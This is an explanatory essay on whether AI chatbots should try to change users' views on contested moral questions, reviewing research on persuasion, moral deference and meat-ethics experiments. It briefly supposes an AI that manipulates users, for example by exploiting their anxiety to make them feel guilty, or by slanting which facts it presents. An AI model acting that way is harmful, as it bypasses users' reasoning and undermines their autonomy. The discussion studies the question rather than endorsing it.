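# Should AI systems try to change users' moral views on contested questions?

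## What it means for an AI to change someone's moral view

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, AI systems that developers train to produce text. People ask them for recipes and computer code, and also ask them moral questions. Some of these questions are contested, meaning that informed and reasonable people still disagree about them, such as whether abortion is wrong, whether to eat meat, and how much to give to charity. Should an AI that talks with so many people try to change their views on such questions?

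This matters now because so many people use AI systems. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations, users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Ethics was one of the nine domains of advice, and the 6% excludes general questions of opinion.

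### Four policies

Suppose a user types: is it wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken? The AI's developer could have given it any of four policies.

- *Decline.* The AI replies that it does not discuss moral questions of this kind, and stops there.
- *Balanced answer.* It sets out the main positions and the best reasons for each (the birds' suffering, the price of protein, the view that animals' interests count for little) and favours none of them.
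- *View when asked.* It answers the question, perhaps with "probably yes", and explains why. Had the user asked only for a curry recipe, it would have given the recipe.
- *Unprompted advocacy.* The user does ask only for a curry recipe, and the AI argues against buying the chicken.

Moral advocacy is arguing for a moral view with the aim that the listener adopts it. An AI that gives its view when asked can gradually become an advocate. For example, it might expand one sentence of opinion about eating meat into five paragraphs, then bring the subject up again the next time the user plans dinner.

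Models already differ in which policy they follow. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to fill in a survey, saying that doing so would require it to defend positions on deeply contested questions as though it had grounds for confidence. *MillStone* (2025) tested a range of models on disputed public issues and found that most of them rarely refused to pick a side. Claude Opus 4 tended to refuse, but it stopped refusing once the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even when the arguments for the two sides were evenly matched. Some replies fall between declining and giving a balanced answer. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Claude model asked about abortion took no stance and gave neither side's reasons, but it listed the topics at stake (including bodily autonomy and religious belief)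 and offered factual information.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why a fifth policy, under which the AI has no effect on anyone's beliefs, would fail. Developers could train a model until conversations with it left opinions unchanged, but the training would penalise every change of mind, including changes for good reasons. The resulting system would have to withhold strong arguments, or lie, to keep users from changing their minds.

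As an alternative, Stray proposes measuring balance by surveying people on each side of a dispute about whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides share equally. An answer that 55% of vegetarians and 55% of meat-eaters call fair would be chosen over one that 80% of vegetarians and 30% of meat-eaters call fair. The chosen answer may still change minds, and Stray doesn't object to that. Balance in this sense is therefore a policy about how the AI presents a question, and it doesn't guarantee that users' views will stay the same.

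### Facts, principles and where the contested begins

The chicken question is partly a factual one for biology, about whether chickens in crowded sheds suffer and how badly. It is also partly a moral one, about whether their suffering counts and how much it counts against a cheap dinner. An AI can change a user's verdict by changing their view on either part.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, makes the same distinction with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or it might leave the facts alone and pressure the person, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. The person may end up supporting the development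 either way, but only in the second case has the AI changed their values.

Philosophers have often explained mistaken moral beliefs as ignorance of non-moral facts. If that explained most moral disagreement, an AI could inform people and stay out of moral argument. Smyth (2019) criticises the explanation in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, and the chicken case gives some reason to agree with Smyth. Two people can read the same welfare report, accept every line of it, and still disagree about whether a bird's pain matters. They might even agree that causing needless suffering is wrong but disagree about what counts as a need. Informing people is not neutral either, because someone has to choose which facts to include. Stray notes that a text containing nothing false can still deceive through omission or cherry-picked examples.

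Other moral questions are settled. Informed and reasonable people agree that torturing a chicken for fun is wrong, and it would be strange for an AI to give a balanced answer about it. But people dispute which questions are settled, and every way of deciding seems to take a side.

One way to decide whether a moral question is contested is to count how many people hold each view. Stray would represent the positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many, and compares this to Wikipedia's editors deciding which views are too fringe to include. But this method can treat a popular error as a legitimate position. In much of the world in 1800, it would have classed slavery as an open question at best. The other way is to look at the quality of the reasons for each view, but then somebody has to judge them. A vegan may think factory farming is as plainly wrong as dog-fighting,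 and that calling it "contested" concedes too much, while a poultry farmer may not see why anyone raises the question.

A chatbot's developer largely decides which questions it treats as contested and which as settled, through its training and written rules. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that companies could gain power simply by deciding which positions their models will and will not argue for. Sorting questions into contested and settled is one way of making that decision.

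### Reasons, deference and manipulation

Researchers use "persuasion" broadly to mean changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whatever the method, though most of the ethical argument is about which methods are used.

One way an AI can change someone's moral view is by giving them reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a friend who tells you not to buy a certain bicycle. The friend is no authority on your taste in bikes, but reminds you that you want it for a flat, paved ride to work and that you have picked a downhill mountain bike. You then see the mistake for yourself. In the chicken case, a user reads the AI's description of a broiler shed, reflects that they would never keep a dog like that, and can find no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

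Moral deference is adopting a moral view because a source holds it. For example, a user might give up chicken because an AI said eating it was wrong, without being able to explain why it is wrong. Deference is often sensible outside ethics. Landes and colleagues give the example of believing a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter, without checking. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so, though philosophers disagree about whether such deference is a fault.

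Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deception or by exploiting a weakness. An AI manipulates a user if it notices their anxiety about being liked and tells them that their friends will despise them for ordering the chicken.

Real conversations mix the two. Someone may drop the mountain bike partly because the friend's point was good and partly because it was this friend who made it. To separate these influences, Landes and colleagues looked for signs of deference. If people follow advice more readily from an adviser they rate highly, they are responding partly to the adviser's standing. If a recommendation without reasons sways people as much as one with good reasons, the reasons are probably not what swayed them.

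Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits deception well, but it doesn't easily explain how nagging and guilt trips could be manipulative, since the target almost always notices them. According to the entry, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously immoral. So whether an AI manipulates a user by making them feel guilty about eating chicken could depend on whether eating chicken is seriously wrong, which is the question in dispute.

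An AI also cannot justify its influence by saying that some influence is unavoidable. A balanced answer has to put one side first, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of either survival or death, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear "90% survival". The Stanford entry gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other but are still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. By the same reasoning, the need to put one side first would not excuse a developer who chose the order to push users towards one view.

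### How researchers measure persuasion

Finding out whether anybody changed their mind takes an experiment, because logs of real conversations contain only what people ask and what the model replies. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of the logs in its own study.

In the usual design, participants rate a claim, researchers randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and everyone then rates the claim again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. The control group shows how much ratings would have changed anyway, through second thoughts or through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low first answers to land nearer the average the second time. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI too, but about a neutral topic, so that merely talking to a chatbot could not explain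 the result.

In a hypothetical experiment, two hundred people rate the claim "eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong" from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). Half discuss it with an AI that argues for the claim, and the other half chat with the same AI about gardening.

| Average rating | Before | After | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about chicken | 40 | 52 | 45 |
| Talked about gardening | 40 | 43 | 43 |

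The first group's ratings rose by 12 points and the control group's by 3, so the effect is 9 points. Cohen's d, the most common effect size, divides that difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the standard deviation is 30, d is 9/30, or 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At the six-month follow-up, the gap is 2 points, a d of about 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from chance with only a hundred people in each group.

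Changes in people's views can largely fade within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A study that measured views only on the first day would have missed this decline.

Percentage points can describe either a share of people or an average rating. Suppose that everyone in the example then picks a free lunch, and that 70 of the 100 people in the control group take the chicken, compared with 61 in the other group. The difference of 9 percentage points is in the share of people who chose the chicken. Hackenburg and colleagues also use "percentage points" for movement in an average rating on a 0–100 scale, so their 12.9 does not mean that 13 in every 100 people changed sides. A shift of 9 on that scale might mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

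Cohen's d can also mislead, because it divides the change by a measure of spread, and studies differ in which measure they use. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot built to shift their judgments and others with a neutral one, so each person served as their own control. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 on a nine-point scale. The reported d for this change of about 0.4 points is 0.735, which is close to "large".

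### Ratings and behaviour

A participant may move a slider on a moral question because the argument is fresh, or to please the researcher, without changing how they act. A late follow-up removes some of this doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that politeness towards a researcher is a poor explanation for an effect that lasts for months. But the follow-up still measured only a rating, and a change in one rating may not extend even to a closely related one. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot shifted how immoral people judged an act to be, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on how severely they would punish it.

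*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In two experiments with nearly 15,000 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. In the second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 versions, the analysis could have missed a modest link. Still,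 giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for gathering signatures.

A changed rating, then, is a poor guide to what a person will do. A change in behaviour is also weak evidence of a change in moral view. The effect on attitudes was mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already had. Someone who signs a petition against factory farming after talking to an AI may have thought it wrong for years and only now acted, in which case the AI changed their behaviour but not their moral view. To show that an AI changed a moral view and that the change mattered, a study needs to measure both attitudes and behaviour, preferably some months apart. The behaviour should also demand more than the minute or so it takes to sign a petition. Giving up chicken, for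 example, is a decision a person has to make again at every meal.

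## Laboratory experiments on whether reasons change moral judgments

Whether an AI can argue people out of a moral view depends partly on whether anybody can. Psychologists disagree about this, and much of the disagreement goes back to *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001). Jonathan Haidt proposed that people usually reach a moral judgment by intuition, a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, and come up with reasons afterwards. In his view, someone who sees a man kick a dog condemns it at once, and thinks about needless suffering later, when a friend asks why.

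In Haidt's model, people constantly influence each other's judgments, but an argument works mainly by giving the listener a new intuition. A description of a broiler shed might turn someone against factory-farmed chicken by making them feel sorry for the birds, while a valid argument that didn't change their feelings would do little. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment against their first intuition, but thought this was rare.

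### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Haidt and two colleagues' interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. The interviewer read out a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then played devil's advocate, pointing out, for example, that no harm had been done. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict anyway, saying things like "I just know it's wrong". Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

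About four of the 25 or so students who had condemned the siblings' incest changed their minds within one interview, assuming no one moved the other way. That is a notable share for a single conversation on this subject, though people usually cite the 68% of all students interviewed who still condemned it afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that people who condemn the siblings do have reasons, and that the interview discourages them from giving them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was on a scale from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone (20).

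Royzman and colleagues then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom thought the siblings had done wrong. Nineteen of the 21 were reminded of the precautions in the story and told firmly that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one of their reasons. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so by Haidt's criteria they looked dumbfounded. Yet at the end of the interview, none of the 21 could believe that the siblings and those close to them would avoid bad consequences.

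When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of these students said they had felt pressure to answer as though no harm were possible, or had assumed they were supposed to. Some had even withdrawn reasons that the speech didn't refute, such as that the siblings could have hurt each other. The risk of harm can still be a reason to condemn an act that turned out to be harmless, just as someone can still condemn drunk driving after learning that the driver got home safely.

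In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Fourteen students accepted both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that "not OK" had only meant that society disapproves. Only one of the 53 students therefore fitted Haidt's definition.

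*Reasons or rationalizations* defends dumbfounding against this count by arguing that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the judgment rests on it, so Royzman and colleagues may have ruled out people who were in fact dumbfounded. The objection seems fair, since Royzman and colleagues themselves accept that people may first judge an act wrong and then infer that it must do harm, and neither set of interviews can establish which came first. But the interviews do show that people will give up a reason in conversation while still believing it, so anyone who judges an argument by what the other person concedes will overestimate how well it persuaded them.

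### Reasons on paper

Written reasons avoid some of the social pressure of an interview. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas. They then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their first choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their first choice as better.

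The participants who read both sets of reasons were in much the same position as a user who gets a balanced answer from a chatbot. If the result carries over, a balanced answer to a moral dilemma won't change most readers' judgments. Unlike the participants, however, a chatbot user can argue back.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used the Julie and Mark story to test whether a stronger argument or more time to think would change people's judgments. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, then judged the case either immediately or after extra time to reflect. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only for people who had the extra time. This suggests that people can respond to the quality of a moral argument if they stop to think, even on a subject as emotional as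 incest.

The result has not replicated well. Researchers in the Czech Republic repeated the experiment twice with larger samples and published both attempts under the original's title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). Herec, Sýkora and colleagues describe the first attempt in detail in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The original had 142 participants and a small effect (a partial eta squared of 0.04, so the combination of argument strength and time explained about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors). The first replication had 347 students, who rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

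| Average acceptability | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Waited two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The gap between the columns is 0.15 points in the top row and 0.14 in the bottom row, and neither is distinguishable from chance. If reflection helped people appreciate a good argument, the gap should be wider in the bottom row. In the second replication, with 717 students, the strong argument did have a very small advantage, but extra time did not increase it.

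Herec and colleagues point out that their students found the siblings' behaviour much less acceptable than the original participants had, and that firm views are harder to change. The students also answered on their phones after a lecture, which may not be the best setting for moral reflection. Still, two larger experiments that found no effect of reflection are stronger evidence than a smaller one that found an effect.

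It's also unclear which way reflection shifts people's moral judgments. In another experiment, Paxton and colleagues found that people who first worked through puzzles designed to encourage reflection gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring the greatest overall good. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed attempts to replicate the paper, including one in which the puzzles made no such difference. PsyPost describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. A developer can't assume that users who think harder will end up closer to any particular moral theory.

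### Counterexamples and the veil of ignorance

Philosophers often argue against a general principle by describing a case in which it gives an unacceptable answer. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether such cases change the public's moral beliefs. They chose a principle that most people endorse: when lives are at stake, use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. In their counterexample, called Transplant, killing one patient would provide organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong.

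Online participants judged a series of short stories and then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle. One group's last story was Transplant, while the control group's had no moral content. Nobody offered an argument or mentioned any conflict, but the Transplant group still agreed with the principle less than the control group, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.79 immediately afterwards and 0.59 about six hours later.

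A second experiment replicated both results. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay, so they could not be repeating an earlier answer. The effect was smaller but still there. A randomly chosen control participant would have rated the principle higher than a randomly chosen Transplant participant about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

Horne and colleagues suggest that counterexamples succeed where outside evidence fails because they reveal a conflict between two of the person's own beliefs. People can dismiss a statistic about the death penalty more easily than their own verdict on the surgeon. But about two-thirds of participants in each experiment didn't return for the later session. Their initial ratings were similar to those of the people who returned, which is reassuring, but the later results rest on 67 people in one experiment and 117 in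 the other.

I would worry more about the wording of the principle.

A participant might have taken "whatever means necessary" to mean great effort or expense, and noticed only after reading about the surgeon that it also covers murder. If so, they learned what the sentence meant without changing their moral view. Horne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think most people would have had killing in mind from the start, given the mention of life and death.

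The veil of ignorance is another device from philosophy, made famous by John Rawls. People behind the veil choose without knowing which of the people affected they will be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Participants first answered a version of a dilemma from behind the veil, then gave their view on the ordinary version.

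One experiment involved a real $200 donation that could cure one American of blindness through an American charity or two people in India through an Indian charity. As Karen Huang explained to Marketplace (2020), participants behind the veil of ignorance imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. Afterwards they were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity. The exercise also made choices more utilitarian in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about self-driving car policy. Huang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations, such as that any exercise in taking another person's perspective would have the same effect.

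A later study found the same effect on a question under public debate. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked participants whether hospitals short of ventilators should give priority to younger patients, who have more years of life to lose. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning increased support for this policy in a sample of 414 people and in a replication with 1,276. Older participants, who had opposed the policy, came to favour it.

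These are some of the most consistent results in this literature, but the veil exercise favours utilitarian answers by design. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected has the best odds under whichever option saves the most of them. A person who thinks they owe more to their compatriots, or that doctors must never choose between patients by age, can reply that the veil hides the facts that matter. An AI that suggested the exercise to every undecided user would therefore be taking a side.

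### Judgments that change on their own

People also change their moral judgments when nobody has tried to persuade them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then gave them the same dilemmas six to eight days later. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 49% changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those who crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so most of them did not make only a small shift near the midpoint.

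Few of these changes look like the result of reflection. When 241 participants answered a third time, those who had changed their rating before were more likely to change it again. Someone who had found a good reason to change would probably have kept the new answer. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the rest may be measurement error, since a person can click 3 one week and 5 the next without meaning much by either.

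Rehren (2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral values were about as unstable as answers to dilemmas, so the oddness of the dilemmas doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) see this kind of variation as a problem for any AI adviser that treats a user's values as fixed.

People's tendency to change their answers even without hearing an argument is also a problem for any study that measures views before and after one. Suppose 100 people judge a dilemma, read an argument, and judge the dilemma again a week later, and 20 of them change sides. Going by the figures above, about 14 people would have changed sides anyway, so the study would need a control group to avoid crediting the argument with all 20 changes.

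The error gets worse if researchers choose people by their first answer. If only those who condemned an act hear the case for it, researchers will mistake every spontaneous change among them for persuasion and miss the people drifting the other way. Haidt's interviews had no control group, so some of the rise from 20% to 32% could be drift, although people presumably drift less within one sitting than over a week. Stanley and colleagues had a better comparison because some of their participants read only reasons for the choice they had already made.

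Unstable ratings can also make a real effect hard to detect. The correlation between the ratings in the first two weeks was 0.66. If ratings are equally spread out both times, the standard deviation of individual changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.66)), or about 0.82, times the standard deviation of the ratings. In the earlier example about chicken, ratings had a standard deviation of 30, so individual changes would have a standard deviation of about 25 points even without persuasion. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 3.5 points, so the argument's 9-point effect would stand out. With 30 people in each group, it would be about 6.4 points, and the researchers could easily miss the effect.

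### When argument works

Argument seems to change people's judgments most on questions they have not yet settled. Few participants had probably considered whether saving the most lives could require murdering a patient, or how a self-driving car should choose between victims, and a single case or exercise was enough to change their judgments on these questions. Most people already have a firm view on incest, however. Horne and colleagues expected strong convictions to be harder to shift with a counterexample, especially convictions people have expressed in public, because a person can always deny that the counterexample is relevant to their belief.

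This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in their arguments, participants and measures. To test it properly, researchers would need to give the same argument to people who hold the same view with different degrees of conviction. The evidence that time to think makes a difference is weaker still, given the failed replications, though two minutes is a short time to reconsider a moral view. People who change their minds about eating meat, for example, may take months to do so.

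Laboratory experiments also differ greatly from the situations in which people ask a chatbot moral questions. Most participants had nothing at stake, and Horne and colleagues' six-hour follow-up is short for a study of moral belief. People who ask about abortion have usually heard arguments on both sides, and may have friends or fellow church members who would mind if they changed their view. Researchers have since run experiments in which a chatbot gives advice on moral dilemmas, but hypothetical cases such as the runaway trolley are still unlike real decisions.

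An experiment also cannot establish that people's new answers are better than their old ones. A committed utilitarian would say that the participants who read about the surgeon gave up a true principle because of a misleading case.

Classroom studies come closer to real moral disagreement. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) found that teaching people philosophy changed their views on issues such as abortion and eating meat. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) found that 43% of students who discussed the ethics of meat in class afterwards called eating factory-farmed meat unethical, compared with 29% of students who discussed charity instead.

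## Field experiments on whether moral argument changes behaviour

Students who say on a questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical may still buy it at lunch. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer therefore recorded both their students' opinions and their food purchases. Cokelet and Singer had taught the topic before and expected students who studied it to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, having found in earlier research that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

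### A week on the ethics of meat

The experiment took place in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. For both topics, students read a short article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, who raised points on both sides. The students in the charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life.

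The meat students read "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" by the philosopher James Rachels. Rachels (1998), in *Animals and ethics*, had already given a short version of the argument for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason.
2. Modern factory farms cause animals considerable suffering.
3. We could easily feed ourselves without eating these animals, so our only reason for eating them seems to be that we enjoy the taste.
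4. Enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason for causing so much suffering.
5. It is therefore wrong to produce and eat factory-farmed meat.

The argument doesn't assume that animals have rights, or that their suffering matters as much as a person's. Almost everyone accepts the first step, and the second is a matter of fact. Someone who accepts the first four steps can still question the move from producing meat to eating it. In *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, May and Kumar (2022) discuss the objection that one shopper's choice may not affect how many animals a farm raises. They reply that people influence each other's diets, so one person's choice can affect demand by changing what others eat. They add that supporting a cruel practice can be wrong even if it would continue without you.

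About a week after the discussions, the students filled in an anonymous questionnaire. The meat students were more likely than the charity students to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical (43% against 29%, as mentioned earlier) and to say they should feel guilty about eating it (37% against 25%). The gap was smaller on whether they planned to choose other food when they could (42% against 37%). The teaching assistant seems to have mattered too. Among the meat students, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another.

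The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45% for the meat group and still 52% for the charity group. The drop lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading.

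Hardly any students became vegetarian. The researchers checked the purchases of those who bought the least meat and found only one who seemed to have given it up after the class. Most of the change came from many students buying meat a little less often.

Students' opinions predicted their purchases poorly. The correlation between agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what students bought. Even the stated plan to avoid factory-farmed meat had a correlation of only −0.22 with that share. The class may have changed behaviour partly in ways other than changing opinions, such as making ham less appetising or prompting students who already disapproved of factory farming to act on it.

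One reason to be cautious about the result is that the receipts were not part of the original plan, so the researchers could not register their analysis of them in advance. They had meant to rely on $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, which 10% of each group used for a vegetarian or vegan item. But only a third of students used their voucher, and the margin of error was about six points either way, so the researchers could have missed an effect almost as large as the one in the receipts. Assignment to groups was also only partly random, and every assistant who taught the meat topic was a vegetarian.

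### Adding a film

The optional video also complicates the result. It was an 11-minute advocacy film with footage from factory farms, and 33% of the meat students said they had watched all of it. The persuasion may have come entirely from the footage rather than from Rachels's argument.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested this with 730 students in three Riverside courses. This time everyone read Rachels and discussed the argument. About half watched the film first, which left them 39 minutes for discussion instead of 50. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians.

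The film made no detectable difference to what students said they believed. Across both groups, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% after the class. By then, 51% of students who saw the film agreed, compared with 56% of those who didn't. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36% of the film group did so, compared with 41% of the others.

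The film may have mattered more for what they bought. For each experiment, the table gives the share of all campus purchases, including snacks and drinks, that contained meat.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: studied meat | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| 2017: studied charity | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 2019: studied meat, with film | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| 2019: studied meat, no film | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| 2019: not in these courses | 30.7% | 30.4% |

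Meat purchases fell by 8.7 percentage points in the group that saw the film and by 4.7 points in the group that did not. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in the group without the film was barely distinguishable from chance, and it was no longer detectable when the researchers counted only purchases of at least $4.99.

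The 2019 experiment is still good evidence that the class reduced meat purchases, because this time the researchers registered their main predictions and tests in advance. Purchases also fell by a similar amount whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. The weakest point is the comparison group, students who weren't taking any of the three courses. The researchers randomised only who saw the film, not who studied the ethics of meat.

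### A talk about climate and health

Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a similar trial in ten economics classes at Occidental College. Half of the classes heard a 50-minute talk about meat, and the other half heard about economic inequality. The meat talk spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, and left out the suffering of farm animals. Students who heard it also received a list of plant-based meals in the college dining halls, and the speaker ended by urging them to eat less meat.

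Accounts of the first year differ. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% among students who heard the talk, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same trial, reports that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained statistically significant through the academic year.

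The later follow-up supports the more optimistic account. In *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023) analysed more than 100,000 meals bought by 213 students. Over the whole period, students who had heard the talk were 5.6 percentage points less likely than the control group to choose a meal with meat. The estimated effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third.

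The talk's measured effect grew over time, probably because the mix of students changed. Some graduated each year, and the talk seems to have had little effect on those in their final year. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the effect was much steadier, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points, which is still large for a single talk.

The researchers randomised only ten whole classes, so the trial has fewer independent observations than meals, and one unusually keen class could noticeably affect the result. Before the talk, the control group also bought meat in 66% of meals, against 59% in the other group, although the analysis compares each student's purchases with that student's own earlier ones.

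It's also hard to say how far this was moral persuasion. Receipts don't show whether someone gave up beef to limit climate change, which is a moral reason, or to avoid heart disease, which is probably self-interest.

### Why the average effect is so small

These three experiments are among the most encouraging in a large literature. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants, in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*. On a scale like Cohen's d, where 0.2 counts as small, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. For appeals to animal welfare it was 0.03, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

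Even these figures may be too high. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so an average of the available studies tends to exaggerate the effect. When Green and colleagues corrected for this, the overall average fell to 0.01.

Earlier reviews were more positive, largely because they included weaker evidence. In one meta-analysis, nine of the ten largest effects were on attitudes or intentions, and the tenth came from a study without random assignment. Green and colleagues included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. Each trial also needed at least 25 people per group or at least ten clusters, such as classes, in total. When they added 22 studies that narrowly missed these criteria, the average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

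In the first experiment of *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025), 73% of people who had watched a video about the environmental costs of animal farming used a café voucher on a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of people who had watched one about renewable energy. But one group had only 22 people and the other 17, each person chose a single meal, and an experiment this small can easily produce a large difference. In the second experiment, in which 102 students chose a meal for a formal dinner, the corresponding figures were about 20% and zero.

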